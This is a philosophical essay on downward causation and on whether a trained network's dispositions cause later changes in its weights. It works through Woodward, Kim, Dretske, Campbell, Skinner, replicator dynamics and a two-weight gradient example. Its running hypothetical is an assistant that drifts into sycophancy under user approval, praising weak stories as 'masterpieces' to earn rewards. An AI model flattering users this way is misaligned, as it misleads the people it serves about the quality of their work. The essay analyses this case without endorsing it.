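Ellis's example of a gas passes the test when the effect is its pressure. Fully describing the molecules takes six numbers for each, more than a trillion trillion in all, but just two numbers, the temperature and the volume, can replace them. But the result depends on the choice of effect. Woodward notes that explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics. He also allows for approximate cases, in which the higher-level variable accounts for most of the variation in the effect. He claims only that such explanations are legitimate. A complete lower-level explanation would be just as good if anyone could produce one.

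To apply the test to the assistant, the company would take several copies with the same disposition at noon but different weights, and train them all on the same users for an hour. If the effect is the exact list of weights at one o'clock, the disposition fails the test, because the copy with two units swapped would end up with a different list. If the effect is how flattering the assistant is by then, the disposition passes with that copy, and the company would need copies with unrelated weights to test it properly.

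The case that a disposition causes a later disposition is therefore stronger than the case that it causes particular weights. In the nerve cell, a given voltage has the same effect on a given channel however the charges along the membrane are arranged, so the claim of downward causation holds for individual parts. Nothing similar holds for a particular weight in the assistant, because different weights may do the same job in different copies. A defender of downward causation could say more loosely that the noon disposition places the later weights somewhere in the large set that produces strong flattery. That may be true, but it restates the claim that one disposition causes another.

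Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe what goes wrong when a variable's effect depends on how it is realised. Doctors once measured total cholesterol, which is the sum of a low-density kind that promotes heart disease and a high-density kind that protects against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of the low-density kind adds two points of risk and each unit of the high-density kind removes one. A diet that raises total cholesterol by ten units could then add twenty points of risk or remove ten, depending on which kind it raises. Raising total cholesterol is therefore an ambiguous intervention with no single effect on risk.

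Traits are ambiguous in this way even apart from the weights, because a word like "flattery" covers several tendencies, as the scores from Yang and colleagues showed. Two engineers might each lower a combined flattery score by ten points, one by making the assistant stick to correct answers and the other by making it harsher about short stories. If users mostly paste in stories, the second change would greatly reduce the praise available for approval, while the first might hardly affect it. Specifying the whole disposition would remove this ambiguity, but another would remain if different weights with the same disposition responded differently to training.

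### How specific a cause should be

In *Mental Causation*, Stephen Yablo (1992) argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect required and leave out what it did not. He imagines a pigeon that pecks at red things and nothing else, and that pecks when shown something scarlet. Crimson would have worked as well, so the proportional cause is that the thing was red. "It was coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon ignores blue. Similarly, if any weights that made the assistant equally flattering would have led to the same increase in flattery, then on Yablo's account the proportional cause of the increase is the assistant's tendency to flatter rather than its exact noon weights.

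List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, take a cause to be a property that makes a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when the property is present and would not have occurred if it had been absent. Suppose the noon tendency makes this kind of difference to the later increase in flattery, and the increase would have happened even if slightly different weights had realised the tendency. Then the exact noon weights do not make the difference, because the increase would have happened without them. The higher-level property therefore excludes its realisation as a cause, which reverses Kim's conclusion. Whether a real case is like this depends on the facts, so List and Menzies treat the exclusion principle as sometimes true and sometimes false.

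The program reads the noon weights to compute the new ones, so it would be odd to conclude that they caused nothing. The conclusion is more plausible if it is limited to how flattering the assistant becomes. The exact noon weights may make no difference to that, though they certainly make a difference to the exact weights that follow.

Blanchard doubts that causes have to be proportional. Firing a gun at someone from close range does not always kill them, so "the gun was fired" is not specific enough to guarantee a death, yet if the person dies, the shot is plainly a cause. Woodward likewise treats proportionality as something to look for in a good explanation rather than a condition every cause must meet.

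But Blanchard also describes a case where Woodward's amended definitions seem to count too many things as causes unless proportionality is required. A court convicts only if all three of its judges vote to convict. The first judge becomes nervous whenever she votes to convict, even if she never learns the verdict, so it is her vote that makes her nervous, not the verdict. Some ways of changing the verdict involve changing her vote, however, so the amended definitions count the verdict as a cause of her nervousness. Requiring proportionality would rule this out, because changing another judge's vote changes the verdict but leaves her just as nervous.

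A broad trait can wrongly count as a cause in the same way. Suppose users reward only one kind of flattery, praise for their stories. Some ways of lowering the assistant's overall flattery score also reduce that praise, which changes later training. Under the amended definitions, overall flattery is then a cause of the new weights, although only the praise for stories affected them. An experimenter could discover this by changing each kind of flattery separately.

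Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *Program Explanation*, defend higher-level explanations without claiming that higher-level properties themselves produce effects. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, the direct cause is a particular molecule striking the glass hard enough to break a bond. But the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would hit that hard, and in this sense the temperature "programs" for the crack. Similarly, the assistant's tendency to flatter could program for a change in its weights by making it nearly certain that an hour of replies would include some praise for users to approve. This explanation is informative even to someone who knows which replies earned approval, because it shows that others would have earned it if those had not. People can therefore accept Kim's view of where causation happens and still think that an engineer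 learns something from being told that the assistant was a flatterer.

### What an internal state indicates

The philosopher Fred Dretske instead looked for the mind's causal role in how learning wires up a brain. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes a triggering cause, which makes something happen now, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room cools, a switch in the thermostat closes and the furnace comes on. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician who connected the switch to the furnace is a structuring cause, because with different wiring the same drop might have opened the garage door.

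Dretske thinks that learning can do the electrician's job. Suppose that an animal's internal state reliably occurs when a certain condition holds outside, and that a certain movement brings a reward in that condition. Learning then connects the state to the movement because the state indicates the condition. A state that occurred at random would not have led to reliable rewards. So what the state indicates helps to explain the physical fact that the state now causes the movement.

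The assistant could acquire a connection like this. Suppose early training left it with a group of units that become active when a user shares their own writing. Users approve when the assistant praises their own stories and do not care whether it praises other people's. Over many updates, the program strengthens the route from those units to words of praise. Afterwards, when a user pastes in their own story, the units become active and their activity leads to praise. The structuring cause is the relation between the units and users' own writing, together with users' approval of praise for that writing. The assistant's outputs also matter, because it had to praise some stories before users could approve of the praise. Its general tendency to flatter has no special role beyond making those outputs likely.

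Kim (1991), in *Dretske on How Reasons Explain Behavior*, objected that this only moves the problem. Dretske uses physiology to explain the movement and meaning to explain why the internal state causes it. But strengthening a connection is also a physical event with physical causes. In the assistant's case, the program strengthened the route by doing arithmetic on stored numbers, and a complete list of those calculations would account for the new weights without mentioning what any unit indicated. Kim's question about what is left for the higher-level property to cause then applies to the wiring.

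The best reply is that a network's weights do not determine what its units indicate. Indication is a relation between activity inside the network and conditions outside it, so it can change while every weight stays the same. The company could take two identical copies of the assistant, give one ordinary users, and shuffle the approvals for the other, so that praise is approved just as often but approval no longer correlates with the units' activity. The route from the units to praise should grow stronger in the first copy than in the second. Both copies began with the same weights, so those weights cannot explain the difference.

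Kim could answer that the relation supervenes on the individual episodes, each with its request, its pattern of activity and its approval, and that these episodes were the cause. This is true, and it raises Baumgartner's problem again for the relation and the episodes. But it also makes the lower level much wider, since it now includes the users and what they wrote. To apply Woodward's test here, the company could vary the particular stories while keeping the overall relation between units, writing and approval the same. If the route ended up about equally strong each time, the relation would explain its strength, and the details of the stories would add little to the explanation.

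### Two formal measures

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro*, measure causal power with a quantity called effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the average number of bits that the chosen state gives about its successor. It is high if each state leads reliably to a different successor, and low if the successors are random or if many states lead to the same one. The experimenter then groups the states and repeats the calculation with each group equally likely. Hoel and his colleagues call it causal emergence when the grouped description has more effective information than the original.

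A system with eight states shows how this can happen. Each of the first seven states leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Setting the system to the eighth state gives three bits of information about what follows, because it singles out one successor among eight. Setting it to any other state gives only about 0.19 bits, because seven successors remain possible. The effective information is the average over all eight states, about 0.54 bits. Grouping the seven noisy states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to one bit.

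The comparison between the two descriptions depends on the rule that every state is equally likely. Under this rule, the experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed description, but half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter also chose it half the time in the detailed description, and divided the other half among the remaining seven states, the detailed description would give exactly one bit as well. So the coarse description's advantage comes from a change in how often the experimenter tries each state. Anyone who sees no reason to weight the states equally at both levels can reject the claim that the higher level has more causal power.

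*Reconciling Emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines downward causation in terms of prediction. The definition applies to a system of many parts and a feature of the whole that supervenes on them, meaning that the feature doesn't improve predictions of the future once all the parts are known. Downward causation occurs if the feature still provides information about some part's later state that no single part's earlier state provides. Stricter versions require that no small group of parts provides it either.

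Suppose, for example, that someone tosses two coins, and a machine then turns the first coin to heads if they differ and to tails if they match. The earlier state of either coin alone gives no information about the first coin's new state, because the other coin could have landed either way. But we can predict the new state exactly from whether the coins differ, which is a feature of the pair. This feature therefore carries one bit of information about the new state that neither coin carries alone, and by this definition the pair exerts downward causation on one of its members. The two coins together still determine everything that happens, so the result is compatible with reductionism.

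The definition is also statistical. If something outside the system drives both the whole and the part, the whole may predict the part without causing it, and an intervention would be needed to find out. Rosas and colleagues offer a practical test that avoids estimating the quantity itself. It takes the information that the feature gives about the part's later state and subtracts the information that each earlier part gives separately. A positive result establishes downward causation in their sense. In the coin example, the calculation is one minus zero minus zero. A negative result is inconclusive, because information shared by several parts is subtracted once for each of them. With billions of weights, that overcounting could easily hide a real effect.

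Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, came closest to applying effective information to training. They calculated it between the layers of small networks at successive stages of training to track how it changed. But the states in their calculation were the activity of the units, and the weights at each stage were treated as fixed connections between them. Rosas and colleagues tried their measures on a simple computer simulation called the Game of Life, on simulated flocking birds and on recordings from monkeys' brains.

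No published study appears to have applied either measure with the weights as the parts and a disposition as the feature of the whole. To use the measure from Rosas and colleagues, researchers would have to train many copies of a network from different starting weights and estimate how well the early disposition predicts each later weight. This is feasible for a network with a few dozen weights. Even there, copies that do the same job with different units would complicate the estimate, because the same disposition would go with different changes to any given weight.

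## The comparison with natural selection and learning from consequences

Campbell's 1974 paper took its example of downward causation from evolution: the jaws of worker ants and termites. According to Counterbalance's *Downward Causation*, he asked why these jaws are so well designed for gnawing wood or carrying seeds. A biochemist can explain how an insect's genes direct the production of the proteins that form a jaw. Campbell thought this account was necessary but incomplete, because it does not explain why termites have those genes and not others.

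A termite's jaw bites hard if its muscles attach at the right distance from the hinge. Colonies whose workers bit well gathered more food and left more descendants, so the genes for that kind of jaw became common. Leverage is a property of the whole jaw rather than of any single protein, but it helps explain which genes, and therefore which proteins, termites have today.

Campbell's account adds no new physical force. The proteins form by ordinary chemistry, and termites starve or thrive for ordinary reasons. In *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), Campbell called his general outlook reductionist. He held that the laws of biology, psychology and sociology are compatible with physics and chemistry but cannot be derived from them, and he accepted downward causation only where natural selection operates at a higher level. In the 1974 paper, he wrote that the causation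 runs downward only if many generations are treated as a single moment. Within one generation, genes build a jaw and the jaw affects how many offspring follow. Hodgson, in *Downward Causation*, accordingly places Campbell's version among the weaker ones.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation* illustrates the idea with a snow crystal, an example that has little to do with selection. The chemistry of water gives every crystal a six-fold symmetry but leaves its particular shape open, and once a shape has formed, it restricts where the molecules can be. Snow crystals don't compete with one another or leave descendants, so Campbell's argument doesn't support this example. A reductionist can say that the molecules already in place, rather than the shape, restrict the others.

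The pleasure of reading praise plays the same role for the flattering assistant as leverage does for the termite's jaw. Users approve of a reply because of how the whole text affects them, and their approval changes the weights, though no single weight has that effect on a reader. In one respect this is closer than Campbell's case to a whole acting on its own parts. A termite's jaw affects which genes later termites inherit but doesn't change that termite's own genes, whereas the assistant's reply leads to changes in the weights of the model that wrote it. In another respect the assistant fits Campbell's argument less well, because he was explaining which of many variants survive, and the company has only one list of weights.

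### Selection by consequences

Campbell traced his interest in selection to 1952, when he read the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby on the formal analogy between natural selection and trial-and-error learning. He came to believe that "blind variation and systematic selective retention" is the only way one system comes to fit another. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner also extended selection to what happens within one lifetime. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he described selection as a kind of causation found only in living things, or in machines made by living things.

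Skinner thought selection by consequences worked at three levels. Natural selection shapes species. In operant conditioning, events that follow a behaviour strengthen it, so an individual acquires habits that its genes did not supply. Cultures evolve when a practice helps the group that adopts it. Conditioning is the only one of the three that an experimenter can watch from moment to moment, and Skinner compared it to a hundred million years of natural selection compressed into a very short time.

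Skinner contrasted selection by consequences with classical mechanics, in which a cause pushes on something in the present. The consequences that select a behaviour lie in the past. He argued that an animal acts as it does because similar acts brought rewards before, not for the sake of a coming reward. He therefore disliked the phrase "selection pressure", which makes selection sound like a force. He also held that rewards change the animal, and denied that it stores information about them to consult later.

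This describes the assistant quite well. After an hour of training, the company could delete the record of approvals and remove the button, and the assistant would go on praising stories, because its praise does not depend on future approval. If users later came to prefer criticism, it would still give them what they liked during training. Campbell observed that the products of evolution are likewise fitted to past worlds.

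Skinner said little about machines. He remarked that a computer can be programmed to model natural selection, conditioning or cultural evolution, but only if a living thing constructs and programs it. Modelling conditioning is not the same as being conditioned, but his summary appears to allow that machines can be conditioned. Reward-based training fits the summary better than the remark, because the program scores replies that real people have read and changes which replies they will get next. A person wrote the program, but that makes no difference to what happens in an update.

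It is less clear that selection is a separate kind of causation. When Skinner wrote, nobody had found the physical basis of conditioning, as he acknowledged. Engineers know the full mechanism of reward-based training, and each step in an update is an ordinary cause that precedes its effect. "Selection by consequences" is a good name for the resulting pattern, in which the effects of earlier outputs explain later ones, but ordinary causes are enough to produce it.

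### Cause or statistical summary

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection causes anything. Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), compared it to a force acting on a population. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew (2002) rejected the comparison, as did Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew in the same year. They argued that the causes are what happens to individual organisms, such as one rabbit starving and another escaping a fox. Selection, in their view, is a statistical summary of many such events, much as a mortality rate summarises deaths but does not cause them.

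Roberta Millstein (2006) answered that selection is a causal process in a population, in which physical differences between organisms affect how many offspring they leave. When those differences have no such effect, the changes that follow are drift. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber (2005) defended a similar view using Woodward's account of causes. In an experiment they cited, Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky (1957) started some fruit fly populations with 20 flies and others with 4,000. The frequency of one type of chromosome later varied much more among the populations with few founders. The experimenters had changed how the populations evolved by changing a property of each population as a whole. Reisman and Forber argued that experimenters can manipulate selection in the same way.

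Lawrence Shapiro and Sober (2007) thought that the statistical view relied on a faulty test. The test is whether selection would make a difference if every individual birth, death and mating stayed the same, but nobody can change selection while holding all of those fixed. Woodward made the same complaint about the exclusion argument. Shapiro and Sober's example of a proper test was August Weismann's nineteenth-century experiment, in which he cut the tails off generation after generation of mice. The offspring kept growing normal tails. Weismann could change a parent's tail without changing what the parent passed on, so he could discover that the tail itself had no influence on the next generation.

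Replacing some of the assistant's replies affects its later weights without changing its weights at noon, so its outputs pass the test that the mice's tails failed. A mouse's body has no comparable way to affect its genes. The company cannot test the disposition this way.

On the statistical view, "approval selected for flattery" summarises thousands of updates, each with its own replies and button presses, and the trend towards flattery is not an additional cause of changes in the weights. That seems right, but some statistics have a causal role in training that they lack in nature. When a biologist calculates the average fitness of rabbits, the calculation does not affect the rabbits. A training program usually collects a batch of replies, averages their contributions to the gradient, and then updates the weights once. The computer stores this average and uses it to set the next weights,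 so the average is a cause as well as a statistic. It is not a measure of flattery, however, which the program never computes.

On the causal view, the company could show that selection matters by intervening on it. If it approved replies at random, whether they praised or criticised, the weights would still move, but only by something like drift. It could also base each update on 20 replies instead of 4,000 and see whether repeated runs end further apart. Such results would show that the scoring process and the amount of chance in it play a role. Like Ellis's adaptive selection, they would leave open whether the assistant's own disposition does too.

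### What selection explains about an individual

Sober also argued that selection explains the make-up of a population without explaining why any individual has its traits. Suppose a school admits only children who read at a certain level to one classroom. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam does, since he would read just as well if the school had turned him away. Similarly, selection may explain why all members of a species have thumbs, but each member has thumbs because of what it inherited and how it developed.

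Karen Neander objected in 1988 that this overlooks cumulative selection. Complex organs arise through many small changes. Once selection has made an early version common, an improving mutation has far more chances to occur in an animal that can benefit from it. Earlier selection thus makes the improved version more likely to arise at all, and Neander concluded that selection helps explain why an animal born later has that version. Sober replied that selection can influence which new variants appear in a population without explaining why a given individual has one.

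A model in training is more like a child whom a teacher taught to read than like the children in Sober's classroom. The company changes the assistant it has rather than choosing one from a crowd, so the approvals help explain why this particular assistant flatters more at one o'clock. Someone who agrees with Sober about thumbs can accept that, and Dretske relied on the same contrast when he looked to learning rather than evolution to explain what individuals do. Sober's restriction does apply when a developer chooses among finished models. If the company trains ten assistants and releases the most popular, its choice explains why the public got a flatterer, but not how that assistant came to flatter, which depends on its own training.

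The restriction also applies to single replies. An approval given at 12:30 cannot explain why the reply before it was praise. The weights and the random draws produced that reply. The approval can help explain a reply at 12:45, because the weights have changed in between.

Neander's point about accumulation matters more for dispositions. Suppose that at noon the assistant often calls weak stories promising but calls one a masterpiece only once in a million replies, so users almost never see that word and can hardly reward it. Approval of the milder praise makes all praise more likely, and after a while "masterpiece" appears once in a thousand replies and begins to earn approval itself. Skinner described how experimenters use this process deliberately, building up complex behaviour by rewarding successive approximations to it. An assistant that was blunt at noon might never have come to say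 "masterpiece". The first assistant's early tendency towards mild praise is therefore part of the explanation of its later extravagance, just as the early eye is part of the explanation of the later one.

### Varied outputs and calculated weights

According to Campbell, selection requires variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a means of retaining what is selected. Reward-based training appears to meet all three requirements, with the weights as the means of retention.

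The comparison is weaker for the weights themselves. A population can evolve only in directions in which its members already differ. If all the termites in a region had identical jaws, selection could not improve the angle of the hinge until a mutation changed it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, notes that strong selection also uses up variation, which mutation can take a while to restore. Calculating a gradient requires no such variation, because the program works from a single list of weights and doesn't build a second model to test a change. It then moves billions of weights in a useful direction at once, without selecting among competing lists.

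Reward-based training still needs outputs to vary. If the assistant never criticises a story, the gradient contains no information about how users would have received criticism. Training of this kind selects among outputs and uses the gradient to calculate how to change the weights. Evolution strategies are closer to natural selection because they score copies of the model with different weights, although none of the copies becomes the next model.

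Campbell's word "blind" also fits poorly. The assistant's responses are drawn at random, but earlier training shaped their probabilities, so an assistant that has earned approval for praise will praise more often. Genetic mutations do not generally favour what succeeded before. The assistant's disposition is more like the current make-up of a population, which determines how many animals of each kind selection can act on.

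Retention also differs, because a rewarded reply has no offspring to inherit copies of it, as an animal's offspring inherit copies of its genes. Skinner noticed this about conditioning, where behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it stays in one individual's repertoire. The assistant also does not keep its successful replies as separate items, because the same weights produce every reply.

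Finally, selection may itself change while it acts. Campbell thought that adaptive evolution works best when the evolving thing is a small part of its environment. He doubted that modern nations adapt in this way, because there are so few of them and each one changes the conditions for the others, which can lead to runaway feedback. Similarly, peacocks' tails evolve under the preferences of peahens while those preferences evolve in response to the tails. If months of praise made the assistant's users less tolerant of criticism, its behaviour would also influence its weights by changing the standard by which users judge it. The arithmetic of each update would be the same, but an account that took users' approvals as given would miss this influence.

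### Equations that learning and selection share

Some forms of learning from reward follow the same equation as a simple model of natural selection. The *replicator equation* describes a population whose members act in different ways:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [u(a) − ū]

Here π(a) is the share of the population that takes action a, u(a) is the payoff for taking it, and ū is the average payoff across the population. Actions with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become less common.

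The equation applies to a single learner if π(a) is the probability that the learner does a. Suppose the assistant praises 90% of stories and criticises 10%, and users approve of 80% of the praise and 30% of the criticism. Average approval is 75%, so the share of praise grows at a rate of 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.75), or 0.045. With the same users, an assistant that began evenly divided between praise and criticism would change faster, at 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.55), or 0.125, and one that always praised would not change.

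Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, connected the replicator equation with a theory of learning that the psychologists Bush and Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In a simple version of the theory, rewarding an act raises its probability by a small fraction of the distance to 1. The assistant praises with probability 0.9, so approval for praise closes that fraction of a gap of 0.1. Approval for criticism closes the same fraction of a gap of 0.9 in the opposite direction. The average change in the probability of praise is the fraction times (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 0.045, which matches the replicator equation.

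A real learner changes in jumps that depend on which act it happened to try. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where the steps become so small and frequent that luck averages out. In the working-paper version, they set conditions on the learning model for the two to match. Their learner also consists only of probabilities. The result therefore shows how an earlier disposition and a set of payoffs lead to a later disposition, but it doesn't show what weights contribute, because the model has none.

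*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) came closer to how networks are trained by studying policy gradient methods, the family that includes most reward-based training of language models. In the standard version, the replicator equation gains an extra factor of the act's current probability, so a rare act becomes more common very slowly, even after it has become the better one. With two kinds of reply and equal step sizes, the paper's equations imply that an assistant praising 90% of stories changes at 18% of the replicator speed, and one praising 99% changes at about 2% of that speed.

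Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both coins show the same side. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A policy gradient learner that had settled on heads was slow to switch. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while that of Hedge, a standard comparison method, stayed constant. In this simple setting, the learner's existing tendencies strongly affected how fast it could learn something else.

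They then removed the extra factor with a one-line change to the method. The new rule matches a replicator process exactly, but only if the learner faces a single situation, observes the payoff of every possible act, and keeps a separate adjustable number for each act. A language model meets none of these conditions. It answers many different requests, receives scores only for the replies it gave, and uses the same weights for all of them. An update based on one rewarded reply also changes the probability of others, so a reply can become more common without having been rewarded.

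The learner with separate numbers is nevertheless a clear example of a disposition whose realisation makes no difference. Adding the same amount to all its numbers changes neither its current probabilities nor its later ones. The disposition therefore fully meets Woodward's test for being a cause of the later disposition. This is not guaranteed in a network with shared weights, where the same current probabilities can be realised by different weights and lead to different later probabilities.

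Frank goes further than a match between two particular models and derives a common form for natural selection and most learning algorithms. He begins with the *Price equation*, which divides any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

In this equation, θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, or how much each type's share of the population grows or shrinks. The covariance measures how much types with more of the trait tend to spread more. The other term is the average change in the trait within types, weighted by their fitness.

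Suppose a company has three equally common versions of its assistant, which praise 40%, 60% and 80% of stories, with relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average starts at 60% and rises to about 66.7%, entirely because of the covariance term. If copying also lowered every version's rate by five percentage points, the other term would be minus five points and the average would end at about 61.7%.

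Whether the Price equation counts a training update as selection depends on what the population is. If the population is models and a company trains only one, fitness has nothing to vary with. The covariance term, which measures selection, is then zero, and the entire effect of training is change within a type. If the population is instead the model's possible replies, each weighted by its probability, the same update is entirely selection. A paragraph of praise remains praise, so no reply changes its type, and any increase in the share of praise belongs to the covariance.

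Frank extends the comparison to single models in a different way. He rewrites the covariance as a metric, which reflects how much the population varies in each direction, multiplied by a force, which is the slope of fitness against the trait. He then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and another quantity has to replace the vanishing variation. In the simplest gradient method, that quantity is a step size that the engineer chooses and applies equally in all directions. Frank adds terms for bias and noise and calls the result a universal law of learning and selection.

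Natural selection and learning are unified only in their mathematical form. Frank states that his law is not an empirical hypothesis, and he calls the Price equation a notation for describing change. The equation holds whatever the causes of the change are, so it cannot be used to tell whether flattery was one of them. In selection in the ordinary sense, some variants leave more descendants than others, and replacing the population's variation with a chosen step size removes that feature.

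His distinction between description and deduction is more useful for the dispute over statistics. In the descriptive use of the equation, fitness is defined as whatever growth occurred, so it can only summarise that growth. In the deductive use, someone starts with a rule for performance and works out the next state from it. Training is deductive in this sense, because the program has the scores before it computes the new weights. But a score is not the same as fitness, because the growth in the probability of one reply also depends on what the update did for other replies, through the weights they share.

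### Feelings and by-products

William James used natural selection to argue that feelings must influence behaviour. Thomas Huxley had claimed in 1874 that an animal's consciousness accompanies the working of its body without influencing it, as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive's machinery. James replied in an 1879 article and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that people generally enjoy what is good for them and suffer from what harms them, and that selection could not have produced this match if feelings did nothing. Being burned could just as well feel delightful and breathing agonizing, as long as the body still withdrew from the fire and kept breathing. James admitted exceptions, such as the pleasure of drunkenness, but thought each was either not vital or not universal.

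The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) gave the standard reply. Selection favoured the polar bear's coat for its warmth, even though its weight is a disadvantage, because a warm coat is unavoidably heavy. Feelings might likewise be a by-product of brain processes that help an animal survive. This explains how useless feelings could exist, but James had also asked why feelings fit behaviour so well. A defender of Huxley can say that the brain state that makes an animal avoid fire happens to produce pain. The fit then depends on a law connecting avoidance with pain rather than pleasure, and selection does not explain why that law holds. James's argument therefore keeps some force, but it does not require feelings to have powers of their own, because feelings that are identical with brain states would have all the effects of those states.

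James and Jackson were writing about people and other animals. The argument starts from feelings that people know they have, and is about what those feelings do. It gives no reason to believe that a trained model has feelings.

Some of a model's traits may be by-products of training, whether or not it feels anything. Sober illustrated the point with a toy containing balls of several sizes, each size in its own colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, fall through the holes to the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, and their colour has no effect. Suppose that the assistant's users care only about getting short replies, and that most of its short replies are praise. Training will make praise more common, even though users would have approved of short criticism just as readily. The company would see users approve of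 praise and then see praise increase, although users were approving of the short length. To find out whether praise or length mattered, the company would have to show users praise and criticism of the same length.

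## What the mathematics of a weight update shows

The replicator equation describes how rewards change the probabilities of a learner's acts, but it leaves out the weights that produce those probabilities. The formula for a weight update includes them. When a program trains a network by following the gradient, each step is

new weights = old weights − η × Jᵀ × e

η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses. The output error e lists how much the training score would change with a slight increase in each number the network outputs. The minus sign is there because a lower score is better in this version. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output number would change with a slight change in each weight. Its transpose, Jᵀ, is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and multiplying it by e gives the gradient.

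The error depends on the network's behaviour and on the target, so two networks that behave alike have the same error. Their Jacobians can still differ, because the Jacobian depends on the weights that produce the behaviour.

### The same behaviour from different weights

A network with two weights shows why this matters. It multiplies its input x by weights a and b, so its output is abx. It doubles every input whether a and b are 2 and 1 or 4 and 0.5. An engineer trains each version for one step on a single example, with input 1 and target 3. The error is the output minus the target, and the training score is half the square of the error. The learning rate is 0.1.

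A slight increase in a raises the output by b times that increase, and a slight increase in b raises it by a times that increase. The Jacobian for this input is therefore the pair (b, a).

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (a, b) | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Output for input 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | −1 | −1 |
| Jacobian (b, a) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Weights after one step | (2.1, 1.2) | (4.05, 0.9) |
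| New output for input 1 | 2.52 | 3.645 |

Before the step, both versions doubled every input, so no test of their outputs could have told them apart. Afterwards one multiplies its input by 2.52 and the other by 3.645, which overshoots the target. The earlier disposition and the target therefore do not determine the later disposition. This means the doubling fails Woodward's test and is not the kind of cause List and Menzies describe, whose effect does not depend on how the cause is realised.

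The behaviour still affected the update. If the network had already tripled its input, the error would have been zero and the weights would have stayed the same, whether they were 3 and 1 or 6 and 0.5. Both versions' outputs rose because they were too low, though how far each rose depended on its weights.

If the engineer keeps training on the same example, both versions end up tripling their input. The first approaches the target from below, while the second swings from one side of it to the other and gradually settles. How the weights realise the behaviour then affects the route and the final weights, but not the final behaviour. This is not guaranteed in large networks. Many different dispositions fit the same training examples, so two networks can reach every target and still differ on requests that the training never included.

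### When behaviour has laws of its own

In this example, the two levels fail to *mesh*, a term used by the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield. Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, sorts a system's lower-level states into groups, each of which counts as one higher-level state. The levels mesh if the lower-level laws carry all the states in any one group into a single group later. The higher level then has a deterministic law of its own, since the present group determines the next one regardless of the exact state.

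In the two-weight network, a group contains every pair of weights with the same product. The pairs (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) start in the same group, but one training step puts them in different groups, so the levels do not mesh. On Butterfield's reading, Ellis assumes meshing in all his kinds of top-down causation. If that reading is right, none of those kinds could apply to this network's disposition under this form of training.

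A failure to mesh is not mysterious. Butterfield's example is the pilot-wave theory in quantum mechanics, in which particles have exact positions and move deterministically, although the quantum state seems to jump at random. The theory gives the correct probabilities for those jumps, so a higher level without deterministic laws can still have reliable statistical ones. If a company's training methods produced different realisations of flattery in steady proportions, an assistant's current flattery might predict the range of its later flattery, though not the exact amount.

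Successful meshing would not refute the reductionist either. Butterfield points out that physicists derive the higher-level laws of fluids and diffusion from the behaviour of molecules. He also allows for imperfect meshing, which may last only for a time, hold for all but a small class of lower-level states, or become exact only as the number of particles tends to infinity. For a large AI model, the useful question is how closely its behaviour meshes with its weights, and over how many updates.

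One way to achieve meshing is to push every state towards the same result, which Butterfield calls conforming. Repeated training towards a fixed target of 3 does this, at least for the two starting points above. Butterfield also agrees with the philosopher David Papineau that selection often explains why higher-level categories mesh. For the flattering assistant, this suggests that long training under steady approval could bring different realisations to similar levels of flattery, even if they respond differently at first. The degree of similarity would depend on how completely the approvals determined the best reply.

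Another remedy is to redefine the groups. In the two-weight network, it is enough to record the sum of the squared weights, s, as well as their product, p. If d is the learning rate times the gap between target and output, then one step gives

new p = (1 + d²)p + ds

new s = (1 + d²)s + 4dp

For the first version, p is 2, s is 5 and d is 0.1, and the formulas give 2.52 and 5.85. Neither formula uses a or b separately, so p and s have laws of their own. But s is not part of the network's present behaviour, since both versions double every input even though s is 5 in the first and 16.25 in the second. And p and s together nearly determine the weights, leaving open only their order and signs. Butterfield similarly warns that, in general, merging groups until they mesh can leave them too large to be informative, and dividing them may not produce meshing at all.

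### Steps measured in behaviour

The number s also measures how strongly the network responds to training. One step changes the output by approximately the learning rate times the size of the error times s. This product is 0.5 for the first version and 1.625 for the second, while the exact changes are 0.52 and 1.645. A different training rule can cancel the factor s.

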